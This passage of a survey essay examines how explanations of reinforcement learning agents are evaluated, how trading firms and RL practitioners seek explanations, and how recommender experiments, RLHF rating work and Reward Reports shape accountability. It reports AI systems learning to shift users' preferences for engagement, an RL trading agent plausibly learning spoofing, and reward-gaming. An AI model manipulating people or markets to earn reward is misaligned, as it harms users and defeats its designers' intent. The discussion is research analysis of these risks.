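If the answers were independent, between about 21 and 29 per cent of 400 guesses would be correct in 95 per cent of such studies. The scores for saliency maps and for the next action in words both fall within this range. The score for predicted rewards was well above it, and the score for videos was much higher still.

The answers were not independent, because someone who misread one reward chart would probably misread the next. If the correlation between one person's four answers was 0.2, the standard error would be √(1 + 3 × 0.2) = 1.26 times as large, or about 2.7 points. The result for predicted rewards would still be clearly above chance. The problem is worse when fewer people each answer more questions. *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (2026) used a similar test with four options, in which people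 matched a language model's answers to the objective behind them. Twenty people made 400 judgements, split evenly between two methods. If each person made ten per method, the same correlation would make the standard error 1.67 times as large as the study's statistical test assumed.

The 34.9 per cent for predicted rewards depends heavily on one goal. People identified the agent that was trying to lose a life 50.5 per cent of the time, which they could do just by noticing that its rewards were negative. For the other three goals, they were right about 30 per cent of the time on average. With about 300 answers, that is only two standard errors above chance. The explanation helped people tell negative rewards from positive ones, but it hardly helped them tell the positive ones apart.

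Describing the next action in words also seemed to work for the survival goal, with 46.5 per cent correct. But people chose "survive" in 144 of their 400 answers, and someone choosing it that often without looking at the explanation would get 36 per cent of the survival questions right. Because each goal came up equally often, favouring one answer cannot raise the overall score, but it can make a method look good for that goal.

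The study had no control group, but Gyevnar and Towers suggest that a plain description of the next action could serve as a "no explanation" condition, since it contains nothing about the agent's reasons. Measured against that condition, predicted rewards improved accuracy by only 6.2 points, less than twice the standard error of the difference (3.3 points). The videos improved it by a convincing 24.3 points, but they also let people watch the agent play, so an ordinary clip might have worked just as well as one chosen for its similarity to the current situation.

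The researchers counted an answer as correct if it matched the reward function used in training. But an agent can learn a different goal from the one its designers rewarded, as the CoinRun agents did. That is less likely here than in a new environment, but the researchers saw the agents sometimes make moves that did not suit their goals. Some of the participants' mistakes may reflect how the agents played rather than how well the explanations worked.

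### Why people thought they understood

People rated predicted rewards as the hardest explanation to understand, although it ranked second for accuracy. They rated descriptions of the next action almost as highly as the videos, but the descriptions led to only about half as many correct answers.

A likely reason is that an explanation can be easy to read but contain little evidence about the goal. "Ms. Pacman moves left" is easy to understand, but an agent with any of the four goals might move left. A chart of 40 expected rewards contains much more evidence, but people need some idea of what a reward is to read it. The participants were asked how well the explanation helped them understand the agent's goal. People who don't find out whether their answers were right may judge this by how easily an answer came to mind.

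Saliency maps can also suggest a plausible wrong answer. Towers and colleagues point out that the maps work only if the network relies on the same things that people consider important for a given goal. When participants saw the maps, their most common answer was wrong for all four goals. For the agent that was trying to lose a life, the most common answer was "eat dots".

People were often confident in these wrong answers. Their confidence was a rough guide to accuracy with the videos but nearly useless with the saliency maps. With the maps, they were confident or very confident in 188 of 400 answers, but only 24 per cent of those were right. With the videos, they were confident in 271 answers, and 57 per cent of those were right.

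### Comparisons from 2026

Newer studies test explanations in more realistic tasks, but most are small. In *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration*, Fernandes and Sardinha (2026) had 38 people play the cooking game Overcooked with a trained agent as their partner. The agent repeatedly chose a small task, such as fetching an onion, and could announce its choice. Fourteen people got no announcements, 14 read them on the screen, and 10 heard them spoken. Everyone played four 80-second games.

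The announcements did not significantly affect scores. People averaged 114 points with them and 125 without (p = 0.14). Those with announcements improved faster, by 9.3 points per game against 4.6 (p = 0.09), which the researchers interpret as a possible sign that explanations help people adapt. But they improved faster mainly because they started further behind. Straight lines with these averages and rates of improvement put the group with announcements at about 100 points in the first game and 128 in the last, compared with 118 and 132 for the group without.

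The clearest result was that people felt less of a bond with the agent when it spoke its announcements aloud. They rated the bond at 3.2 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.3 for text and 4.7 for no announcements. This difference remained significant after the researchers corrected for testing 13 ratings. They suggest that a spoken announcement sounds like a commitment, which this agent could not keep because it chose its task afresh at every step. The announcements were faithful when the agent made them but went out of date within moments, and one participant complained that the agent would announce one thing and then do another.

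Zhang and colleagues tested their causal diagrams on eight people with long experience of strategy games. Each expert predicted what would happen next in one situation with a diagram and in another with SHAP values. All eight were right with the diagram and four were right with SHAP. This is encouraging, but only four experts did better with one explanation than the other. If the two were equally good, there would be a one in eight chance of all four doing better with the same one. The conditions also differed in more than the explanation, because the experts could look back at earlier moments of the game only when they had SHAP values. Zhang and colleagues describe the study as exploratory.

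There is better evidence that explanations can help people find faults. *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2021 study of an agent that played Space Invaders but could not see its own ship. After people saw counterfactual states, the share who identified the flaw rose from 57 to 90 per cent.

Rachum and colleagues propose, but have not yet run, a test of whether explanations help someone repair an agent. They plan to break agents, for example by making a temperature sensor read 5°C too high, and give each one to a language model that writes code. The language model could use an explanation method any number of times, and the score would be how well the repaired agent performed. A control condition would have access to the code but no explanation method. The control matters because, in an earlier benchmark they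 cite, no explanation method helped a language model predict another model's behaviour better than having no explanation. The design would allow many comparisons at low cost, but a method that helps a language model may not help a human developer.

### Why ratings are still worth collecting

Satisfaction is a poor measure of understanding, but it helps predict whether people will use an explanation. A manager who finds a reward chart tedious may stop opening it, even if she answered questions about it accurately in a study. Gyevnar and Towers therefore recommend collecting ratings alongside objective measures and checking whether the two agree. By asking about confidence, Towers and colleagues found that saliency maps left people confident in wrong answers, which could be more dangerous than leaving them unsure.

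People's comments can also change how a result should be interpreted. In the cooking study, several people who got text announcements said they had not noticed them until the later games. One was watching the middle of the screen while the messages appeared at the bottom. The text therefore failed to help partly because of where the researchers put it. Scores alone would not have shown this, or that speech damaged people's bond with the agent.

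### What short tests miss

Towers and colleagues designed their test with debugging in mind, but their participants were members of the public, who took a median of 14 minutes to complete the survey. A developer who works with rewards every day might find the reward chart much easier to use. But Fernandes and Sardinha cite a study by Paleja and colleagues in which novices worked better with an agent that reported its status, while experts did worse with explanations. Most people in the cooking study were keen gamers, so its results may not apply to beginners.

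A single session cannot show what happens after months of use. People may learn to read a difficult chart, or they may stop checking explanations that have usually been right. Even Narayan, who tested people again after a day or so, measured only what they remembered.

A wrong guess about Ms. Pacman has no consequences for the participant, but mistakes about a robot in a real building can, and some are much worse than others. A building manager who wrongly expects the robot to enter a busy lobby may send someone to watch it unnecessarily, but one who wrongly expects it to stay out may let it hit someone. An accuracy score treats both errors the same. Researchers could weight errors by their consequences, or at least report each type separately.

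All the agents in these experiments had also stopped learning. If the delivery robot is still learning, a couple of lucky crossings can change its route, so a manager's prediction may be wrong even if she understood the explanation. To test for this, a researcher could let the robot learn between two sessions, ask the manager the same question in both, and record whether she asks for a new explanation before answering.

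## How people at work explain learning systems

People at work have to decide whether they need an explanation, find someone or something that can provide it, and persuade colleagues to accept it, whereas participants in most experiments are given one that researchers have prepared. Sociologists have studied this mostly in finance, where firms let software trade with real money.

### A trading firm and its neural network

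Borch and Min (2022), in *Toward a Sociology of Machine Learning Explainability*, present an ethnographic study of one firm that used a deep neural network's predictions for automated trading and wanted to know the reasons for them. They study what experts and users do to get an explanation, and call for more research on this. Explainable AI researchers usually assess whether an explanation is good.

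They describe the firm's efforts as an interaction between people and a machine, with both anthropomorphic and technomorphic elements. Broadly, anthropomorphic thinking treats a machine like a person, while technomorphic thinking treats a person like a machine. At our junction, one technician might say the delivery robot "doesn't like crowds", which explains its turn by a human motive. Another might ask, "Which way would I go if I had only a crowd reading and four numbers?" The second approach is more useful here because it makes the technician check what the robot can detect, whereas "it doesn't like crowds" would sound just as convincing about the robot that avoids the lobby every morning.

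Borch and Min draw on writing about companionship between species to describe the firm's efforts as an example of human–machine companionship. The comparison has some appeal, since a shepherd can learn to work with a dog without knowing what goes on in its brain. But a firm can retrain a network overnight, and what its staff learned about the old version may not hold for the new one. A study of one firm also can't show how common such a relationship is.

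### Getting a model past management

*The absorption and multiplication of uncertainty in machine-learning-driven finance* (Hansen and Borch, 2021) draws on 182 interviews from across the finance industry, 45 of them with people who used machine learning. One of them built trading models at a large British hedge fund. His team had a model that had done well in ten years of backtests, which simulate trading on past data, and he said it "was the best we had ever done." Senior management refused to use it because nobody could explain where its predictions came from.

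The managers had good reason to be cautious. A worthless model with an even chance of making money each year has a 1 in 1,024 chance of making money ten years in a row. If a fund tries 1,000 such models, there is a 62 per cent chance that at least one will have a perfect record. This is a form of overfitting, in which a model fits chance patterns in old data. Twelve of the 45 interviewees raised overfitting as a problem. An explanation lets managers check more than the record, such as whether the pattern behind the profits has any reason to continue.

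Managers and traders also worry about how a model will behave in a crisis. A model builder at an American hedge fund said that traders preferred simple models such as linear regression because they would never put money on a model they didn't understand. When a fund adopts a model to reduce its uncertainty about the market but can't explain how the model reaches its outputs, it faces what Hansen and Borch call "critical model uncertainty".

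Sometimes the missing explanation comes from outside the firm. A European clearing bank, which settles its clients' trades and lends them money to trade, built a neural network to flag unusual trading. If a client that normally traded every fifteen minutes suddenly sent ten thousand transactions in a second, the head of the bank's risk team would phone to ask whether something was wrong. The network could detect the change but not whether it came from a new strategy or a broken algorithm. The client could explain the change, and the bank could ask about it without knowing how the network worked.

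In 2022 the AFM, the Dutch financial markets regulator, surveyed and interviewed several high-frequency trading firms in the Netherlands. According to its report, *Machine Learning in Trading Algorithms*, most were not much concerned about explainability. They argued that people should judge an algorithm by the orders it sends, regardless of how it arrives at them.

The difference may come from how quickly each kind of firm finds out that its predictions are wrong. High-frequency traders predict prices over very short periods, so they soon have thousands of results to check, while a fund that holds investments for months has far fewer. The Dutch firms were also talking to their regulator, the AFM, which gave them a reason to play down the problem. The AFM did not fully accept their argument, because if an algorithm seems to disrupt a market, someone has to explain its behaviour to establish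 whether the trading was legitimate.

### Do trading systems learn by acting?

In a later study, *Machine Learning, Knowledge Risk, and Principal-agent Problems in Automated Trading* (2022), Borch used 213 interviews to compare trading systems that follow human-written rules with systems that produce their own. A principal–agent problem arises when someone delegates decisions to a party whose goals or knowledge may differ from theirs. Borch found that some forms of machine learning change and intensify this problem because the firm doesn't know how or why the system produced its rules. These forms of machine learning also bring new risks when market conditions change dramatically.

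Firms could lose control of their algorithms even before they used machine learning. ScienceNordic's *Stock markets are facing a major challenge* describes how the American company Knight Capital lost $460 million in 45 minutes in 2012 after its system unexpectedly activated some old algorithms. Because people had written those rules, managers could at least look for the author and ask what a rule was for, which they can't do with a rule that a network has learned.

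Borch's book *Trading Beyond Understanding* develops this work, drawing on more than a decade of fieldwork to examine what he calls "trading automatons". The University of Copenhagen's 2026 announcement of the book describes them as semi-independent systems that learn from markets and act on their own.

That description could apply to reinforcement learning or to a system that learns only to predict prices. In the AFM's simplest example, a supervised model predicts whether a price will be higher one second from now, and a programmer has written a rule to buy if the model predicts a rise. The system trades automatically, but the model has not learned to choose actions. The AFM warns that even firms' own answers can be confusing, because some might say they don't use machine learning in trading although their algorithms rely on prices or other numbers from a learned model.

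Most of these systems seem to have used something other than reinforcement learning. The Dutch firms used supervised learning almost exclusively to predict prices, with some unsupervised learning, which finds patterns in unlabelled data, when they explored new strategies. The AFM found no reinforcement learning in use, though most of the firms thought it might become promising. The clearing bank's network was unsupervised, and Hansen and Borch's other interviewees mentioned linear regression and neural networks. ScienceNordic refers only to "various forms of machine learning" in the newer trading systems. The network at Borch and Min's firm produced "actionable predictions", which suggests supervised learning but doesn't prove it.

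The kind of learning affects what someone has to explain. In the AFM's example, the rule for buying is in the code, so only the prediction needs explaining. Suppose instead that a trading agent learns by acting, with profit as its reward. It holds 1,000 shares and places a large order to buy more. Other traders take the order as a sign of demand, and the price rises by one cent. The agent sells its shares, gains $10 and cancels the order. This is spoofing, an illegal form of market manipulation. A list of the inputs that triggered the order would not show that it was profitable because of its effect on other traders. The AFM considers it likely that a trading algorithm based on reinforcement learning would learn to manipulate the market.

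### What people who build agents want

Only one of the field studies discussed here is about agents that learn by acting. For *Decisions that Explain Themselves*, Wu, Yan and colleagues (2022) held 30-minute video interviews with ten people who frequently used explanation tools in their work on reinforcement learning. The interviewees worked on recommender systems, game-playing agents, wind farms, self-driving cars and research.

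The practitioners wanted explanations to help them find bad decisions, discover an agent's limits and improve it, and help users trust it to the right degree. Finding bad decisions is hard because, as one interviewee said, an unexpected action may be a mistake or a good move too sophisticated for people to recognise. To tell which, these engineers looked for what another interviewee called "persuasive reasoning" behind the decision, but a persuasive explanation can still be false.

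Some explanations led to repairs. One team's self-driving car kept colliding with others in roundabouts. According to the engineer, the explanations showed that "it believes it is at an intersection" but could not find the traffic lights, so the team built a separate module for roundabouts. Another practitioner used a saliency map on an agent that played the strategy game StarCraft II and saw that the agent focused on useless background. The practitioner suspected a misleading reward and changed the algorithm. The change worked, which is better evidence for the diagnosis than the map alone but doesn't prove it.

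Wu and colleagues sort the practitioners' complaints into four pitfalls:

| Pitfall | Example from the interviews | Usual cause |
|---|---|---|
| Simplism | "Unit A attacks because it sees Unit B" | A simple copy of the policy misses its reasoning |
| Parochialism | A tool works on the first level of one Atari game but not on all games | Too little data, or unrealistic assumptions |
| Subjectivism | The explanation credits the agent with reasoning it can't do | Software learned from explanations that human observers wrote |
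| Formalism | A developer has to explain saliency maps every time users see one | The format is abstract or mathematical |

The best example of subjectivism came from another self-driving car. The software's explanation was that the car had accelerated because the next light was about to turn green and the car was concerned that it would not stay green for long. The engineer did not believe that the policy could make this inference and suspected that the car was just going downhill. In Borch and Min's terms, the software gave an anthropomorphic explanation, and the engineer replaced it with one that suited the machine. The roundabout explanation was also anthropomorphic, since it referred to what the car "believes", but it led to a useful change. Human terms are therefore not a reliable sign that an explanation is wrong. It is more important that the explanation leads to a prediction someone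 can test, for instance by sending the car down the same hill with no traffic light ahead.

Everyone Wu and colleagues interviewed already used explanation tools, so the study leaves out people who had given up on them or never tried them. The researchers relied on what people remembered and did not watch them work. They were also designing their own tool, which may have influenced which complaints they emphasised.

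### A tool built from the complaints

The tool, LangXRL, hides one object at a time from the agent and measures how much the agent's action probabilities change. It links these influences across time steps to find which object most affected the decision and which object the decision most affected. It then fills in a sentence, such as "I observed a pedestrian moving right, so I braked to avoid the pedestrian." Users can also edit what the agent observed and see how its behaviour changes.

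Hiding objects tests the agent itself, so some evidence supports the first half of the sentence. The second half presents an effect as a purpose. Suppose the delivery robot enters the corridor and a cleaner has to move a trolley out of its way. If that is the largest effect of entering the corridor, the tool could report that the robot went in to make the cleaner move the trolley. Wu and colleagues designed LangXRL partly to avoid crediting agents with reasons they don't have, but its sentence template can still lead to this mistake.

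Wu and colleagues tested LangXRL with seven developers, secretly replacing ten of the agents' decisions in a driving simulator with bad ones. With LangXRL's explanations, the developers found 61 of the 70 bad decisions (ten per developer), or 87 per cent, compared with 66 per cent with explanations from an earlier method trained on human examples. The developers also reported 33 other decisions as abnormal, and other practitioners agreed that 27 of these were. Wu and colleagues define the share of mistaken reports as a fraction of all reports, which would be 6 of 94, or 6.4 per cent, but they give 18.2 per cent, which is 6 of 33.

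The developers used an interactive display with LangXRL but only plain text with the earlier method, so part of LangXRL's advantage may come from the display. The planted errors also had a known right answer, unlike the strange but possibly clever actions that the interviewees found hard to judge.

### Does an explanation have to show how the system works?

Esposito (2023), in *Does Explainability Require Transparency?*, argues that a machine's decisions can be explained without making the machine transparent. She draws on the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who held that people communicate without access to each other's thoughts. When someone asks a colleague why she did something, the colleague adds information that helps the other person make sense of it, without describing what happened in her brain. In Esposito's view, an explanation succeeds if the listener understands enough to respond,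 object or elaborate. A machine could give such an explanation even if it were produced separately from the process that led to the decision, so developers would not have to make a model simpler and less accurate to explain it.

She also objects to the double standard of accepting stories and rationalisations from people while demanding that algorithms reveal the process behind their conclusions.

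Much of the fieldwork supports her. The hedge fund's managers asked where the money came from rather than what the network's weights were. The clearing bank could act on a client's answer without inspecting its own network. One of Wu and colleagues' interviewees showed users saliency maps, which revealed something about what influenced the agent, but the users still could not tell how the highlighted parts affected its decision.

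The car on the hill is a harder case for Esposito's position. By her standard, the explanation about the traffic light partly succeeded, because the engineer understood it well enough to object. But he could object only because he knew what the policy was capable of, and a passenger would probably have accepted the explanation. Another interviewee described a tool that gave similar explanations for two similar situations in which the agent did opposite things. Such explanations don't give the listener control over the agent, which is one of the things Esposito wants explanations to provide.

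An explanation can leave out most of how a system works and still be faithful about the part it covers. "It took the corridor because the lobby was busy" doesn't describe the robot's network, but anyone can test it by emptying the lobby. Esposito is right that people don't need the whole mechanism, but if they are going to rely on an explanation, they need its claims about the agent to hold up when tested.

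The double standard is also easier to defend than Esposito suggests. A colleague who gives a reason can expect others to hold her to it later, but no one could hold the cooking agent in Fernandes and Sardinha's study to what it announced. Esposito herself warns that a successful explanation doesn't guarantee that people will use the results well.

### Do both sides build the explanation?

Rohlfing and colleagues argued in 2021 that explanation is a social practice in which the explainer and the listener build the explanation together. On this view, the listener's questions and misunderstandings help shape the explanation, so software delivering a finished message to a passive reader is a poor model of how explaining works.

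In these studies, a developer who showed saliency maps to users had to explain each time how the maps worked. A clearing bank could only find out why a client's trading had changed by asking the client. At a hedge fund, the managers decided what counted as an adequate explanation, and they did not accept a strong record in backtests as one.

It is less clear that a machine can help build an explanation. The bank's network did not take part in the phone call, and saliency maps do not adapt when a user is confused. LangXRL comes closer because users can change an observation and see what the agent would do, but they have to think of every question themselves. The clearest example of a machine responding to a person comes from an interactive learning experiment rather than from observing people at work. Sophie, the simulated kitchen robot, looked at objects for longer when it was uncertain,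 and people then gave it more guidance.

An explanation that is built together can still be false. The software that produced the traffic-light story learned from human observers, who had watched agents act and written down reasons that made sense to them. It then gave similar reasons to other people. The explanations therefore depended mostly on what made sense to people and very little on how the agent made its decisions.

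### Does talk of mystery protect the makers?

In *Enchanted Determinism*, Campolo and Crawford (2020) examine what happens when nobody offers an explanation. They use "enchanted determinism" to describe talk that presents deep learning as both mysterious and highly accurate. The sociologist Max Weber had described modern life as disenchanted because people believed they could, in principle, master everything by calculation. Deep learning is a form of calculation, but even experts describe it as magic. Campolo and Crawford argue that such talk shields the makers of deep learning systems from responsibility, because they can claim that nobody could have known what would happen.

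Campolo and Crawford open with AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. One of its moves left Lee "speechless", and a reporter called it beautiful. DeepMind's head later compared the play of its successor, AlphaZero, to that of an alien. Campolo and Crawford reply that AlphaGo was doing mathematical optimisation on a huge scale, after training on a massive set of past games. They also say it analysed every possible move, but it searched only some continuations because Go has far too many. Their account also leaves out that AlphaGo improved by playing against itself. Calling a move "optimisation" makes it sound less magical but doesn't explain why AlphaGo chose it. Schut and colleagues did more to reduce the mystery by finding ideas in AlphaZero's network that grandmasters could study.

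The games show how people talk about learning agents, but not that such talk protects anyone from responsibility, since nobody needed to hold DeepMind responsible for a surprising move. Campolo and Crawford's evidence about harm comes from a classifier. In 2018 Wang and Kosinski reported that a model could identify men's sexual orientation from photographs 81 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for human judges. They suggested that faces contain more information about sexual orientation than the human brain can interpret. Campolo and Crawford argue that the focus on accuracy distracted from the weak causal explanation and from whether anyone should use faces this way.

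Mystery put the hedge fund managers off rather than enchanting them, and they refused to use a model that nobody could explain. The Dutch trading firms fit the theory better, since they treated good results as a substitute for an explanation. Mystery may protect makers mainly from people who can't reject the system. This is often true of people whose photographs a classifier analyses, and it is true of a visitor who shares a lobby with the delivery robot.

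Makers of an agent that learns by acting have less excuse for calling everything about it a mystery. If a robot knocked someone over, its managers might truthfully say that nobody could trace how its network chose the route. But they could still explain why they set the collision penalty at that level, because they chose it themselves.

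## Designing social research on reinforcement and interactive learning

The managers may say they set the delivery robot's collision penalty at 20 to protect visitors. To check this, a social researcher would need to know which other values they tried, what the robot did under each, and who objected. The study of the trading firm probably could not cover such choices, because the firm's network seems only to have predicted prices. Research on a system that learns by acting or from a teacher has to cover the reward, the experiments, the changes between versions, the teaching, and what chances people had to object.

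### Who sets the reward, and for whom?

Recommender systems choose what people see on video and social media platforms. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes one on a Chinese short-video platform with more than 400 million daily users. The software predicts how long someone will watch each video and whether they will like or share it, then combines these predictions into a score. The company weights each prediction according to its business goals. It earns money from advertising, gifts to live-streamers and sales, all of which depend on people using the app. A user's other interests, such as getting enough sleep, affect the score only if they affect what the user watches, likes or shares.

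The reward becomes harder to defend if the system can change what people like. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) compares a recommender that maximises engagement at each step with one that uses reinforcement learning to maximise it over a longer period. The second can increase engagement by moving people towards preferences that are easier to satisfy, for instance because more videos match them.

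They tested this on simulated users. One list of numbers, u, represents a user's preferences, and another, x, represents an item. The item's value to the user is the inner product of the two, u · x. Carroll and colleagues valued each user's choices in three ways: by her preferences at the time, by the preferences she started with, and by those she would have developed if the recommendations had been random. Random recommendations stand in for having no recommender at all. These are the average totals per user:

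| Recommender | Current preferences | Starting preferences | Preferences after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step by step | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Reinforcement learning with a penalty for changing preferences | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning produced the most engagement, but with items that had no value under the users' starting preferences. The penalised version did far better on the last two measures, but its training rewarded those measures directly, so this result is less surprising.

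The experiment shows that such a shift is possible, but not that any platform causes one. Carroll and colleagues designed the simulated users to behave more predictably when they had certain preferences, so the recommender could increase its reward by shifting users toward those preferences. They acknowledge that real users may be different.

Using the method on a real platform would also mean deciding which changes in preference are acceptable. The method would count someone who came to love jazz through a recommender as having moved away from her starting preferences, although she might be grateful for the change. Carroll and colleagues gave all three measures equal weight. At a company, a researcher would want to know who chose the weights, whether users had any say, and whether the company kept the penalty after engagement first fell.

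### Who bears the cost of experiments?

If the delivery robot crosses a busy lobby 100 times to learn what happens, it will hit someone about 20 times. The managers get a better robot from collisions that hurt visitors.

Platforms experiment on far more people. For a week in spring 2022, the short-video platform promoted clips in which 28 celebrities urged viewers to go to sleep. Between 1 and 5 a.m., it raised the clips' scores for a random 10 per cent of registered users, which must have been about 40 million people or more. Late-night use in this group rose by 14.75 per cent. That average could reflect a slightly later night for many people or a much later one for a few who already slept badly, so a researcher should also ask how much the change varied between users.

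Experiments on users are routine. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026) analyses one involving 8,559,252 Netflix subscribers over 60 days in 2025, and describes the tested changes as ordinary updates to the recommender. In *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports*, Gilbert, Dean and colleagues (2022) point out that reinforcement learning in a social setting amounts to an experiment on people, yet technology companies are not held to the established ethical standards for such experiments.

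Academic researchers usually have to get ethics approval and informed consent. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues got approval from an ethics committee and consent from 8,363 people. They paid participants to use either X's algorithmic feed or its chronological one for about seven weeks in 2023, and 4,965 completed the study. People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one became more conservative on policy and current events, by 0.12 standard deviations. When they agreed to change the setting, some of them may not have expected it to affect their opinions.

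A researcher should find out what people knew when the experiment began, whether they could leave, and who had the power to stop it. The researcher should also consider whether the people it burdened were the ones who benefited.

### Which version does an explanation describe?

Suppose a user of the short-video app asked in late May 2022 why she was seeing so many celebrity videos. The campaign had ended on 6 May, and the ranking formula was the same as in April. But Luo and colleagues found that people in the campaign group kept using the app more for several weeks afterwards. They argue that the campaign revealed an interest in celebrities that the recommender had rarely given people a chance to show, and that the recommender then learned from their responses.

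If Luo and colleagues are right, "You see these videos because you like celebrities" would accurately describe the recommender in May but leave out how it came to rank those videos highly. A description of the April version would be out of date. A researcher should record the date and system version with every explanation, and ask whether the speaker means the current policy or how it arose. The most direct test of Luo and colleagues' account would be to retrain a copy of the recommender without the campaign's data and see whether the extra celebrity videos disappeared.

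Switching a system off may not undo its effects on people. In the X experiment, people who moved from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one showed no comparable change in their opinions. Gauthier and colleagues think this is partly because they still followed accounts they had found through the algorithm. An earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram only switched the algorithm off and found no political effect. The comparison on X is imperfect because participants had chosen their original feeds, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

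### Who teaches, on what terms?

People who rate chatbot answers also teach the system, but the preferences they teach may be someone else's. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes three roles for raters, who can extend the developers' judgement, supply evidence, or have authority of their own. OpenAI's researchers described the first role when they wrote about InstructGPT that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". The researchers wrote the instructions, and when choosing raters they counted it against applicants who agreed with them less than 75 per cent of the time. High agreement among those raters therefore partly reflects how they were chosen, and is weak evidence of what the public wants.

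Developers of later models have revealed less about their raters. According to *Decoding Alignment* (2025), Anthropic reported its raters' country, ethnicity, age and education in a 2022 paper, but its documents for Claude 3 and Claude 4 state only that it works with several data work platforms.

Journalists have filled some of the gap. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (Casilli, 2025) reproduces the newspaper's investigation of GlobalLogic, a contractor that supplied raters for Google's Gemini. One rater described choosing whichever of two answers better fitted guidelines that changed too quickly for anyone to enforce consistently. "We had no idea where it was going," she said of her work. Futurism's *AI Grunt Work* puts the raters' pay at $16 to $21 an hour.

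Some newer jobs pay better but are just as insecure. 科技迷M (2026), in *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), describes Katya, a writer who took a job with the data company Mercor after AI had automated much of her field. She wrote model answers and detailed criteria for judging them, without knowing whose AI they would train. The project stopped two days after she started, and a few days later a supervisor told the workers it was over.

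These conditions can affect what a model learns. GlobalLogic at first told raters to skip prompts that needed expertise they lacked, but Android Authority reports that the company later changed this rule, so people rated answers they could not fully judge. If raters prefer cautious answers 80 per cent of the time under one set of guidelines and 40 per cent under the next, a reward model trained on equal amounts of both would learn a preference of 60 per cent, which matches neither set. A researcher who did not know when the guidelines changed might mistake this average for a mild preference for caution.

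Raters may also have no settled preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority's judgement about harm for 18.6 per cent of prompts. Some ratings may not come from people. *OpenAI Has Quality Raters, AI Trainers* (Schwartz, 2026) summarises a report by the news site 404 Media that people paid to train OpenAI's models had cheated by using AI.

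The teacher and the system also change each other. Raters influence the next model, whose answers they then compare, and Lambert asks whether repetitive rating changes their preferences. A researcher could test this by giving the same raters the same 50 pairs of answers every month, mixed in with their normal work. Since the answers would stay the same, any change in the raters' choices would need another explanation. New guidelines could be one, so some raters should keep the original guidelines throughout. Interviews could then help explain any remaining shift, for example by showing whether raters had learned what their supervisors wanted to see.

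### Who can contest a pattern?

Legal rights to an explanation mostly apply to a decision about one person, but a learned policy can do harm through thousands of actions that each look reasonable. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of Los Gatos, a town in California where navigation apps gave each driver a sensible route but sent so many along the same short cut that suburban roads became congested. Residents had no single wrong decision to appeal against, and most of them were probably not using the apps at the time.

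People often cannot see the pattern in what an algorithm shows them, because they scroll through their own feed and have nothing to compare it with. Gauthier and colleagues found that news organisations supplied 27 per cent of posts in X's chronological feed but only 11 per cent in the algorithmic one. They needed about 270,000 posts from each feed to measure such differences.

People sometimes contest a pattern together. Mehta, Rogers and Gilbert (2023), in *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems*, report that China began requiring companies to register algorithms after delivery workers went on strike over the punishing schedules set by food-delivery apps. A researcher could follow a dispute like this from the first complaint and record who got access to the data, what the company accepted as proof, and whether anyone changed the reward or only apologised. A study of the delivery robot should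 include people with offices along the service corridor, because the reward function has no term for noise and 40 robots passing each day might disturb them even if one would not.

### What to collect

Interviews alone cannot answer these questions, because people forget and systems change. The most useful records are these:

- Reward-change histories show who changed a penalty or a weight, when, and what reason they gave at the time. The reasons for rejected proposals are as useful as the final values.
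- Training logs link each version to its data and settings. They should include the random seed, the number that fixes the chance events in a training run.
- Failed runs show how much an official explanation leaves out. If the team trained ten robots with a penalty of 20 and only three learned to respond to crowds, the penalty alone does not explain why the chosen robot does.
- Rating guidelines need dates and every earlier draft, along with the answers supervisors gave when raters asked about hard cases.
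- Recorded teaching sessions show what the teacher saw and did, second by second. With the receptionist, they would show whether she pressed "bad" because of the turn or because the robot had paused.

Some projects already produce such records. *PLLuM* (2025) describes how raters for a family of Polish language models first judged 100 examples with agreed answers, then received individual reports and discussed their mistakes in groups. The rating software logged their work. A researcher with access to the reports and discussions could see how the raters came to agree, which the final ratings don't show.

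These records can expose people who never joined the study. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reports, based on leaked documents, that people read ChatGPT users' conversations to improve OpenAI's models, and that some of these conversations contain sensitive personal information. Before copying any rating data, a researcher should have the company remove such information, or work with it only on the company's premises.

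### Reward Reports

Gilbert and colleagues proposed Reward Reports so that developers would keep much of this history themselves. The template has six sections:

| Section | What developers record |
|---|---|
| System details | Who runs the system, and when this reward applies |
| Optimisation intent | What they reward, what they only monitor, and known ways to earn reward without doing the task |
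| Institutional interface | Whom the system affects, and how those people can contest its actions |
| Implementation | How they built the reward, weighted its parts, and collect data for retraining |
| Evaluation | How they tested the system, and any unexpected behaviour since |
| System maintenance | When to revise the report, and a log of changes with the reasons |

Unlike a model card, which describes a model at one moment, a Reward Report has a change log. An entry for the delivery robot might read: "We cut the penalty from 20 to 10 because parcels were late. The robot now crosses busy lobbies, with a 0.2 chance of a collision each time." The template also has a place to list events that should trigger a new review, such as a demand from a group with the right to call for an audit. That would give the people along the corridor a way to object to a pattern in the robot's behavior.

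The idea does not seem to have caught on. Gilbert and colleagues wrote an example for Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3, with help from Meta's team, and others for a game-playing program, a film recommender and a traffic project. But the project's website, Reward Reports, lists no organisation that has adopted the format. Lambert writes in *Deep RL Course documentation* that the companies behind some of the most influential systems are largely unregulated, so "the burden of documentation falls on the public." The public can fill in much of the template from published papers, but it can't log changes a company made in private.

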